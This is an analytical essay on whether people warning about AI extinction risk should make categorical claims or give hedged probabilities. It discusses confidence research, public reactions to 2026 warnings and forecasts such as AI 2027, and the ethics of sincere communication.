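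The disagreements can also become personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) explains why he had challenged Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that AI is so dangerous, to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. Alexander agreed about debates but called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable. In November, Pinker (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

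The confidence heuristic doesn't help a listener choose between two speakers who both sound certain. If both sides of the AI debate sound certain, listeners must use something else, such as each side's credentials or which side their friends are on.

Politicians know that voters like confidence, so each tries to sound surer than the others, in what Moore and Bazerman call a "confidence arms race". If all of them sound completely sure, voters can't use confidence to judge who is competent. The experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* showed the same pressure on advisers who sold their advice.

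A campaigner could reply that this is a reason to make categorical claims. If opponents say flatly that nothing will happen, someone who says "perhaps 20%" may lose to them, so campaigners need to sound certain just to stay level. Each side's exaggeration is then a sensible response to the other's, and the arms race continues. But a campaigner who argues this way is defending categorical claims as a way to avoid losing ground, and concedes that they will not win much once both sides make them.

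Moore and Bazerman advise people to "report uncertainties with confidence". They give the example of Jeff Bezos, who raised money for Amazon even though he told early investors there was a 70% chance they would lose it all. The example shows that a frank probability can persuade people to act when the stakes are high enough. It doesn't show that candour generally works, because many equally candid founders may have raised nothing.

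The opposing claims about AI also cover different periods. "AI will kill us all" has no date, while Marcus denies only that it will happen by 2030 and expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, so both claims could be true. A listener who notices only that both speakers sound confident would probably miss this, and might decide that the experts contradict each other and that nobody knows.

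### Audiences who already have a view

People in the laboratory rarely care how many animals are in a picture, but many people already have opinions about AI or about those who warn of it. One of Soares's commenters noticed that many people who attack AI safety online seem mainly to dislike effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the work on AI risk. A more confident warning from the same sources would irritate these critics further and give them no new reason to believe it.

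But firm opponents may be a minority. Another commenter cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. A confident speaker may have the most effect on the remaining third or so, who did neither. Axios adds that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. People who distrust the industry for those reasons may welcome a warning about it, even if they have never thought about extinction.

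Not every undecided listener needs certainty, however. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, when he announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers had worried more about climate change, but knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He joined because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it" and because the stakes were so high.

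Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. He is the kind of reflective listener who tended to mark down highly confident forecasters in Palmeira and Heath's experiments. Few people do such calculations, and he was responding to a personal request from a colleague who had changed careers, so his case is weak evidence about the general public. But it shows that a listener can act on a warning without being sure that it is true.

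Most people may react to such arithmetic less favourably. A commenter on Soares's post warned that people often hear that an unlikely event deserves attention because it would be so terrible, and learn to ignore such appeals. In the commenter's experience, critics often assume that the case for AI safety depends on a tiny probability of disaster, and some see this as a manipulative trick. Soares replied that people do a lot of damage when they say "even if the chance is very small" but believe that the chance is substantial. He is right that they understate their own view, and they can correct this by giving the larger probability without claiming certainty.

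### How people heard "more than 10%"

Events in September 2026 informally tested the third step, that audiences hear hedged claims as doubt. Coxon's post about his resignation drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios, and his warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger supported it. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added his estimate. Both claims are hedged, since the first uses "could" and the second is a probability.

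Axios reported that people outside the companies heard a safety alarm. If listeners heard hedges as doubt, many should instead have concluded that even Anthropic's own expert thought extinction unlikely. A 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but almost nobody outside would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave it a one in ten chance of disaster. On this account, the number frightened people, who largely missed the uncertainty behind it.

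Critics of the number complained that it sounded too authoritative. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says that 10% "sounds scientific" but is "a hunch with a percent sign". In her view, listeners who accept the number are trusting the reputation of the person who gives it. To show how much experts disagree, she cites a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 experts in AI and forecasting. Estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest median for any group was 4.75%.

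*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that giving a probability implies both expertise and evidence. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks most non-technical people heard an expert estimate when Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said "10%". Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and Gold does not consider him an expert in the sense the public assumes. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could study earlier outbreaks, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

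Marcus doubts the speakers more than the number. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger know what their colleagues believe, but sees less reason to think that people at AI companies have broad expertise about how the world works. He is especially critical of the idea that a superintelligence could kill everyone, which he says nobody on their side has explained well.

Some people who give such numbers share the critics' doubts. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the risk at 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk and Gold are therefore right that listeners should not treat 10% like a weather forecast. But people can use a probability to make a judgement clear without claiming to have measured anything. If Hubinger had said only that AI poses serious risks, as Gold would have preferred, readers could not have told whether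 he meant one chance in a thousand or one in two.

Their objection applies even more strongly to categorical claims. If nobody has enough evidence to put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, nobody has enough to call it certain. Some listeners may forgive a flat claim more easily because they take it as a slogan and expect no calculation behind it, but then they also learn less from it about what the speaker thinks.

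Hedged claims can also lose their details as people repeat them. Shendruk describes Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The earlier date resembles Coxon's warning that developers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Readers seem to have combined the two warnings into one that neither man gave.

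These reactions do not show which wording persuades better. Journalists and bloggers described how they thought others had heard the number, and people who feel strongly are more likely to write. A post can collect millions of views from readers who find it ridiculous. Hubinger's position at Anthropic, Coxon's resignation and the coming stock market listing would all have attracted attention whatever words the two men had chosen. Nobody knows how the public would have reacted to a flat "AI will kill all humans" from the same person in the same week.

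To test this directly, researchers would give similar audiences categorical and hedged versions of the same warning about AI, then measure what each audience believed and did. Experiments on restaurants, witnesses and sports forecasts provide only indirect evidence.

### Could a flat claim still move people further?

Someone who gives up the third step can still defend categorical claims. Even if listeners give a categorical claim less weight than a probability, it may shift their beliefs more, because it is further from what they already believe.

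This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on listeners being foolish. But it assumes that they compromise between their own view and the speaker's. Some may simply ignore a claim that seems absurd to them. Imagine 100 listeners who all start at 5%:

| Claim | Listeners who ignore it | Listeners who move halfway | Where those listeners end up | Average rise across all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
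| "It will happen" | 80 | 20 | 52.5% | 9.5 points |
| "There is a 30% chance" | 20 | 80 | 17.5% | 10 points |

The averages are nearly the same, but the flat claim produces 20 people who think extinction is more likely than not, while the hedged claim produces 80 who put the risk at roughly one in six. A protest group that needs a few committed volunteers might prefer the 20. A campaign for a law or a treaty, which needs broad support, might prefer the 80, if people who put the risk at one in six would vote accordingly.

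A commenter on Soares's post described a similar choice. Bold claims make people who worry about AI more likely to get a hearing, but also more likely to lose the argument by attracting ridicule and powerful enemies. In 2025, the commenter thought that being ignored was the greater danger. That judgement may have become outdated after September 2026, by which time lawmakers and millions of other people had begun to argue about extinction. Campaigners who already have an audience gain less from claims whose main advantage is getting noticed.

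## Can a categorical claim about AI catastrophe be shown wrong in time to matter?

The experiments on witnesses and advisers suggest that a confident error costs a speaker more trust than a cautious one. A campaigner could accept this and reply that nobody will ever catch an error about AI catastrophe in time to punish it. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a claim about what follows once somebody builds superintelligence, so it can turn out in only three ways:

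| What happens | What it shows about the claim | Who is left to judge the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | Nothing | Everyone |
| Somebody builds it and everyone dies | The claim was true | Nobody |
| Somebody builds it and people survive | The claim was false | The survivors |

The speaker could be proved wrong only if someone built superintelligence and humanity survived, which would happen after governments had decided whether to allow it. If the campaign exists to influence that decision, the speaker gets the advantage of sounding certain with no risk of being discredited before the decision is made.

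### Why no event is likely to refute the title soon

Listeners can punish an error only if they learn what happened and the speaker can't deny the claim. Both conditions are hard to meet for the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if people survived a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that its builders had used better methods than today's, and that the title, read narrowly, covers only today's methods.

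Smaller events cannot refute such claims either. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. They write that "we are not sure at all" whether the next rung is the fatal one. So when a company releases a more powerful model and nobody dies, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the ladder had another rung. They also think there may be no "warning shot", a lesser disaster before the fatal one, so the absence of one does not count against their claim.

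The campaigner is therefore right that nobody can directly refute the categorical claim for now, but nobody can check a hedged claim such as a 20% estimate either. The lack of feedback is a reason to choose the categorical claim only if it persuades more people to begin with.

Listeners can also judge the speaker before the outcome is known. They can consider the speaker's earlier warnings, forecasts with specific dates from people who seem to be on the same side, and the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. These are poor substitutes for learning whether the claim is true, but critics of AI warnings already use all three.

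### A warning about nanotechnology

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) shows how an old forecast can be used against the person who made it. Yudkowsky and Soares list dangers that people once played down, such as leaded petrol. The reviewer responds with alarms that proved false, including Malthus's predictions about population and the Y2K computer bug, and adds that "Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity 'no later than 2010'."

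When he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would be invented "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the passage, which also reports that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, expected it around 2013. Yudkowsky did not give a date for human extinction, but he wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology that could destroy the planet, and thought that humanity would either create superintelligence or wipe itself out.

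His plans from the same period were similarly mixed. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought it had to come before nanotechnology. He also thought it equally possible that both technologies would develop more slowly, and said he would be overjoyed to have until 2020. In a passage about funding, he wrote that "beliefs should be expressed in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

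So the reviewer turned a guess about an invention into a flat prediction of extinction. Yudkowsky had warned in the same document that any sentence "may be taken out of context and quoted". Even with the quotation corrected, he is open to some criticism, because the technology he feared had not arrived by 2010 and he had been close to certain about what people would do with it.

It is harder to say how much an error from his youth should count. Garfinkel thinks it is informative because Yudkowsky was then, as now, unusually confident that a new technology would bring disaster. He also cites a 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's small team would build an AI surpassing humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel admits that he chose unflattering examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He notes that Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before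 2003, though in Garfinkel's view without acknowledging these mistakes. All this might give a sensible listener a modest reason to discount Yudkowsky's 99%, but almost no reason to doubt the arguments in the book.

The Guardian's reviewer reached a similar view. He compared Yudkowsky's estimate with a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, or 9% among those who had thought most about the question. But he conceded that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and thought everyone with an interest in the future had a duty to read the book.

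### How *AI 2027* became a failed prophecy

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might automate its own development. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

*AI 2027* was hedged from the start. The blog post that launched it, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the group had tried to make the main developments the most likely ones, then filled in details that were each improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AI adopts in the story.

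The year in the title was also only the authors' most likely year, which can be much earlier than their median, the year by which they think there is an even chance the event will have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 a 10% chance each, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong.

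In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Journalists reported this as a delay to the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was fairly careful, writing that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) was careless, beginning "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". He had made no such prediction, and even in the scenario he co-wrote, the AI's weapons kill nobody until three years after that date.

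In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that they had never been confident of 2027 and that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". They also complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new model's later estimates. Inc. reported that Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 to 2034, but his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, had moved by about two and a half years.

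The forecasts then moved back again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median of 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) or January 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
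| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Likely to arrive during 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had told readers to expect revisions in both directions. The November change came after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that this had surprised them. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred.

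None of these forecasts was categorical, and the November one has a condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A calibrated forecaster should also change a forecast when the evidence changes. But a listener may fairly conclude from swings this large that the group cannot date these events to within a few years. That weakens the case for the dates but has little bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous when it came.

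Critics tend to conflate the two. In his November essay, Pinker writes that 2027 is "about six weeks from now" and that, "mercifully", the authors' medians were somewhat longer. He reports the group's views accurately and quotes the passage that puts the killing in mid-2030, but the joke still leaves a hurried reader with the impression that the group expected doom by the new year. When 2027 ends with humanity alive, many people will probably remember the group as wrong about extinction, though it never predicted extinction for that year.

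The case counts against the defence of flat claims, because it shows that critics can attack a warning long before anyone can test its main claim. It also shows that hedging gives weak protection, because journalists can remove the hedges and then report that the forecast failed.

### "None of that has come to pass"

Some critics treat every year without disaster as a failed warning, whether or not anyone made a specific forecast. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, lists years of warnings from the technology industry about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass."

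The list mixes different kinds of claim. For the supposedly imminent, unimaginable risks, Jones links to a May 2023 news report about industry leaders' warning of extinction. The warning, a statement from the Center for AI Safety, gave no date, so three years without a catastrophe cannot show it to be wrong. Jones also discusses Coxon and Hubinger, but the periods they mentioned have not ended. The clearest failures on the list are other people's predictions about other subjects, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years.

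Whether a year without catastrophe should reassure anyone depends on when catastrophe could happen. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe each year. One year without catastrophe should lower her estimate that the danger is real to 44%, and five should lower it to 25%. If she thinks instead that catastrophe can't happen before superintelligence, then a year without either is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

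The second case is closer to what most people who warn about extinction believe. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore evidence against predictions that superintelligence would exist by now, but almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

Track records also mislead in a way specific to extinction. People can look back only on extinction warnings that did not come true, because nobody would survive one that did. The record would therefore look equally bad whether the warnings had been foolish or humanity had been lucky. Warnings that people act on can also look mistaken. The Guardian's reviewer counts Y2K as a false alarm, but programmers spent years repairing systems beforehand, and it is hard to know how much damage they prevented. If governments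 agreed to ban superintelligence and everyone lived, some people would say the campaigners had worried about nothing.

Few listeners will reason this carefully. "They have been saying this for years" is easy to remember and repeat, and explaining why it proves little takes several paragraphs.

### Who pays when a warning seems to fail

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both kept an audience, although the speaker is the obvious person to lose trust. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, eight months after the headlines about his revised forecast. The Guardian's reviewer recommended Yudkowsky's book despite his supposed error. These cases show that a speaker can survive such criticism, but not how many readers stopped listening or how many more invitations either man would otherwise have had.

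When one speaker's claim is shown wrong, allied speakers may also lose credibility if audiences don't distinguish between them. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, discusses Stop AI's slogan, the AI Futures Project's forecast and Hubinger's estimate together under the label "prophets of doom". The article also includes a newer estimate from Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. These claims differ in their certainty, dates and predictions, but a reader could easily remember them as one claim by one group.

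Wennerberg complains that the researchers sound too calm to mean what they write, while nobody doubts Stop AI's sincerity. His essay is good evidence that outsiders judge these speakers together. But he doesn't accuse any of them of a failed forecast, so the essay is no evidence that one speaker's mistake makes people distrust another. Jones comes closer to showing that, by holding Gates's prediction about spam and Elon Musk's about Mars against people who warn about AI.

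The cause as a whole might suffer too. Garfinkel worried in 2022 that very high estimates of doom could make people concerned about AI seem irrational or cultish, and so hurt efforts to recruit and keep people. Jones argues that hyperbole "dilutes the substance" of risks Jones considers real, such as AI that helps build bioweapons or attacks infrastructure. Both arguments are plausible, but neither writer measured the effect.

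In the experiments on advisers and witnesses, speakers who made a mistake also lost trust with new audiences, and a mistake on a side issue reduced trust in what they said about the main one. None of those experiments tested whether one speaker's error reduces trust in another speaker on the same side.

The effect on allies could even be positive. When the confident witness in Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiment turned out to be wrong, the hesitant witness's rating rose, although both had made the same mistake. A cautious AI researcher might likewise look better beside a campaigner whose categorical forecast had failed. That would depend largely on whether the audience saw the two as rivals or as members of one movement, and Jones and Wennerberg both saw a movement.

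If the damage does spread to allies, campaigners have too much incentive to make flat claims, because they get all the extra attention while cautious colleagues who never agreed to the wording bear part of the damage.

### Forecasts that survive a quiet decade

If everyone is alive in 2036, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, because a risk of a little over 10% leaves a nearly 90% chance of survival. Nor would it disprove Musk's estimate of about 20% or the 10–25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for a catastrophic outcome.

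The protection is reasonable, but it makes such speakers hard to hold to account. Suppose a listener thinks two experts are equally likely to be right, one who puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%. After a decade without catastrophe, she should be 47% confident in the first and 53% in the second, so ten years of evidence would have given her almost no help in deciding whom to trust. The same ten years would have disproved a flat claim that "it will happen by 2036."

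Forecasts worded without a probability are even harder to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks how likely Anthropic thought that prediction was, because some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", suggests more than 50% while other statements don't. The author expected events to refute the forecast by the middle of 2027. Even if they do, nobody will be able to say how wrong Anthropic was unless it discloses the probability it had in mind.

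A hedging speaker can accept more accountability by also forecasting smaller events that would happen sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the numbers in their story against events and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They had filled the story with "concrete, falsifiable predictions" so that they could do this. The forecasts mostly tested the speed of AI progress, and a group could predict that very well and still be wrong about extinction. Even so, a record of tested forecasts gives listeners more evidence for judging a speaker than a percentage alone.

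Forecasters who do this also give their critics material. The AI Futures Project got its hostile headlines because it published dates and then revised them in public, whereas someone who had said only that "AI will kill us all" would have had no date to revise.

### When is a flat claim worth the risk?

An invented example shows how a campaigner might weigh persuasion now against the chance of losing credibility later. Suppose a flat claim persuades 40% of an audience, but only 10% if critics discredit it before the audience has to decide. A hedged claim persuades 30% throughout. If *p* is the chance that critics discredit the flat claim in time, its expected share is

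40% × (1 − *p*) + 10% × *p* = 40% − 30% × *p*

This is more than 30% only if *p* is below one third. In general, the break-even chance is the flat claim's initial advantage divided by the amount it stands to lose:

break-even *p* = (flat − hedged) / (flat − discredited)

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for AI:

| Flat claim persuades | After critics discredit it | Hedged claim persuades | Break-even chance |
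|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| 32% | 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 40% | 25% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 67% |

The second row fits the experiments in which certainty added little, such as the restaurant recommendation. In those cases, even a small risk makes the flat claim a mistake. If stating a probability doesn't make the speaker any less persuasive, as Gaertig and Simmons often found, the break-even chance is zero. The third row describes a forgiving audience, like the participants who kept giving substantial weight to advisers they had seen fail. The last row describes an audience that takes careful wording as a sign that the speaker isn't really worried. Wennerberg mentions a *New York Times* reporter, Joe Bernstein, who could not understand why someone who believed the apocalypse was near would respond with a long, carefully worded post.

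The chance of losing credibility also grows with time. If it is 10% a year, it reaches 27% after three years and 34% after four, so in the original example the flat claim is the better choice only if the decision comes within about three years. At 20% a year, the decision would have to come within one. A campaigner who adds a date to the claim raises the yearly risk, and so does an ally who adds one, if audiences treat them as a single group.

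This seems to favour categorical claims for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, because important decisions would then have to come very soon. But the forecast could be wrong. If progress is slower than expected, the decisions come later, and the missed forecast gives critics a reason to dismiss the people who made it. Campaigners would then need the audience for longest, just when it was most likely to have stopped listening.

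The break-even chance falls further if allies also lose influence. Suppose the flat speaker has nine cautious allies, each with an audience of the same size, and each ally persuades two percentage points fewer people if critics discredit the flat claim. The break-even chance then falls from 33% to 21%, or to 13% if each ally loses five points.

Maximising average support can also be the wrong goal. If a treaty needs the support of 35% of the audience, a hedged claim that persuades 30% never succeeds, and the flat claim is the better bet even if critics will probably discredit it. If the treaty needs just 25%, the hedged claim always succeeds and the flat one only adds risk. A movement therefore has more reason to risk the flat claim when it is far from winning than when it is close.

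### Should a sincere speaker make this calculation?

Many people would object that someone who believes humanity is in danger should say what they believe, not choose the wording that will go unrefuted longest. A speaker who picks "will" because critics cannot refute it in time is relying on the audience's inability to check. Even if the claim turned out to be true, the speaker would have treated listeners as people to manage.

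Yudkowsky set out a stricter rule in 2000, when advising allies on how to write for newcomers. Writers could leave things out, but they should say only what they personally believed, and a reader who later learned the whole story should not feel lied to by the introduction. By that test, a person who is 99% sure can call a book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if the rest of the book makes the qualifications clear, but a person who is 20% sure cannot. It would be just as misleading for the person who is 99% sure to say "there is some risk" because it sounds more respectable.

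The calculation is therefore legitimate only for choosing among statements the speaker believes. Someone who is nearly certain may reasonably choose between "this will kill us" and "I think there is a 95% chance that this will kill us", since both are close to the truth as they see it. Most people who have published estimates are not that certain, so they cannot legitimately make the categorical claim.

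Exaggeration hides information that the public needs, even if, as a campaigner might argue, it is a small wrong when everyone's life is at stake. Suppose ten experts all say "AI will kill us", though two are 99% sure and eight are 20% sure. Their average estimate is about 36%, but listeners have no way to discover that, and might accept emergency measures that most of the experts would not think justified. Speakers who exaggerate also risk being exposed, because researchers discuss their estimates on podcasts and forums. A critic who finds a speaker saying "20%" there and "will" at a rally can discredit the speaker before superintelligence exists.

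Honest writers can still show emotion. Yudkowsky applied the same rule to emotions as to facts, and said writers should invoke only feelings that they themselves think are fit to act on. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and is frightened by it can say both, which would answer Wennerberg's complaint better than false certainty would.

Such a speaker can also be categorical about the present. The AI Futures Project hedges its dates, but in November its forecasters wrote that "Companies are not on track to align" an AI able to replace their researchers. Critics can dispute a claim like that now by examining what the companies are doing, so the speaker is not shielded by a lack of feedback, as someone predicting extinction is.
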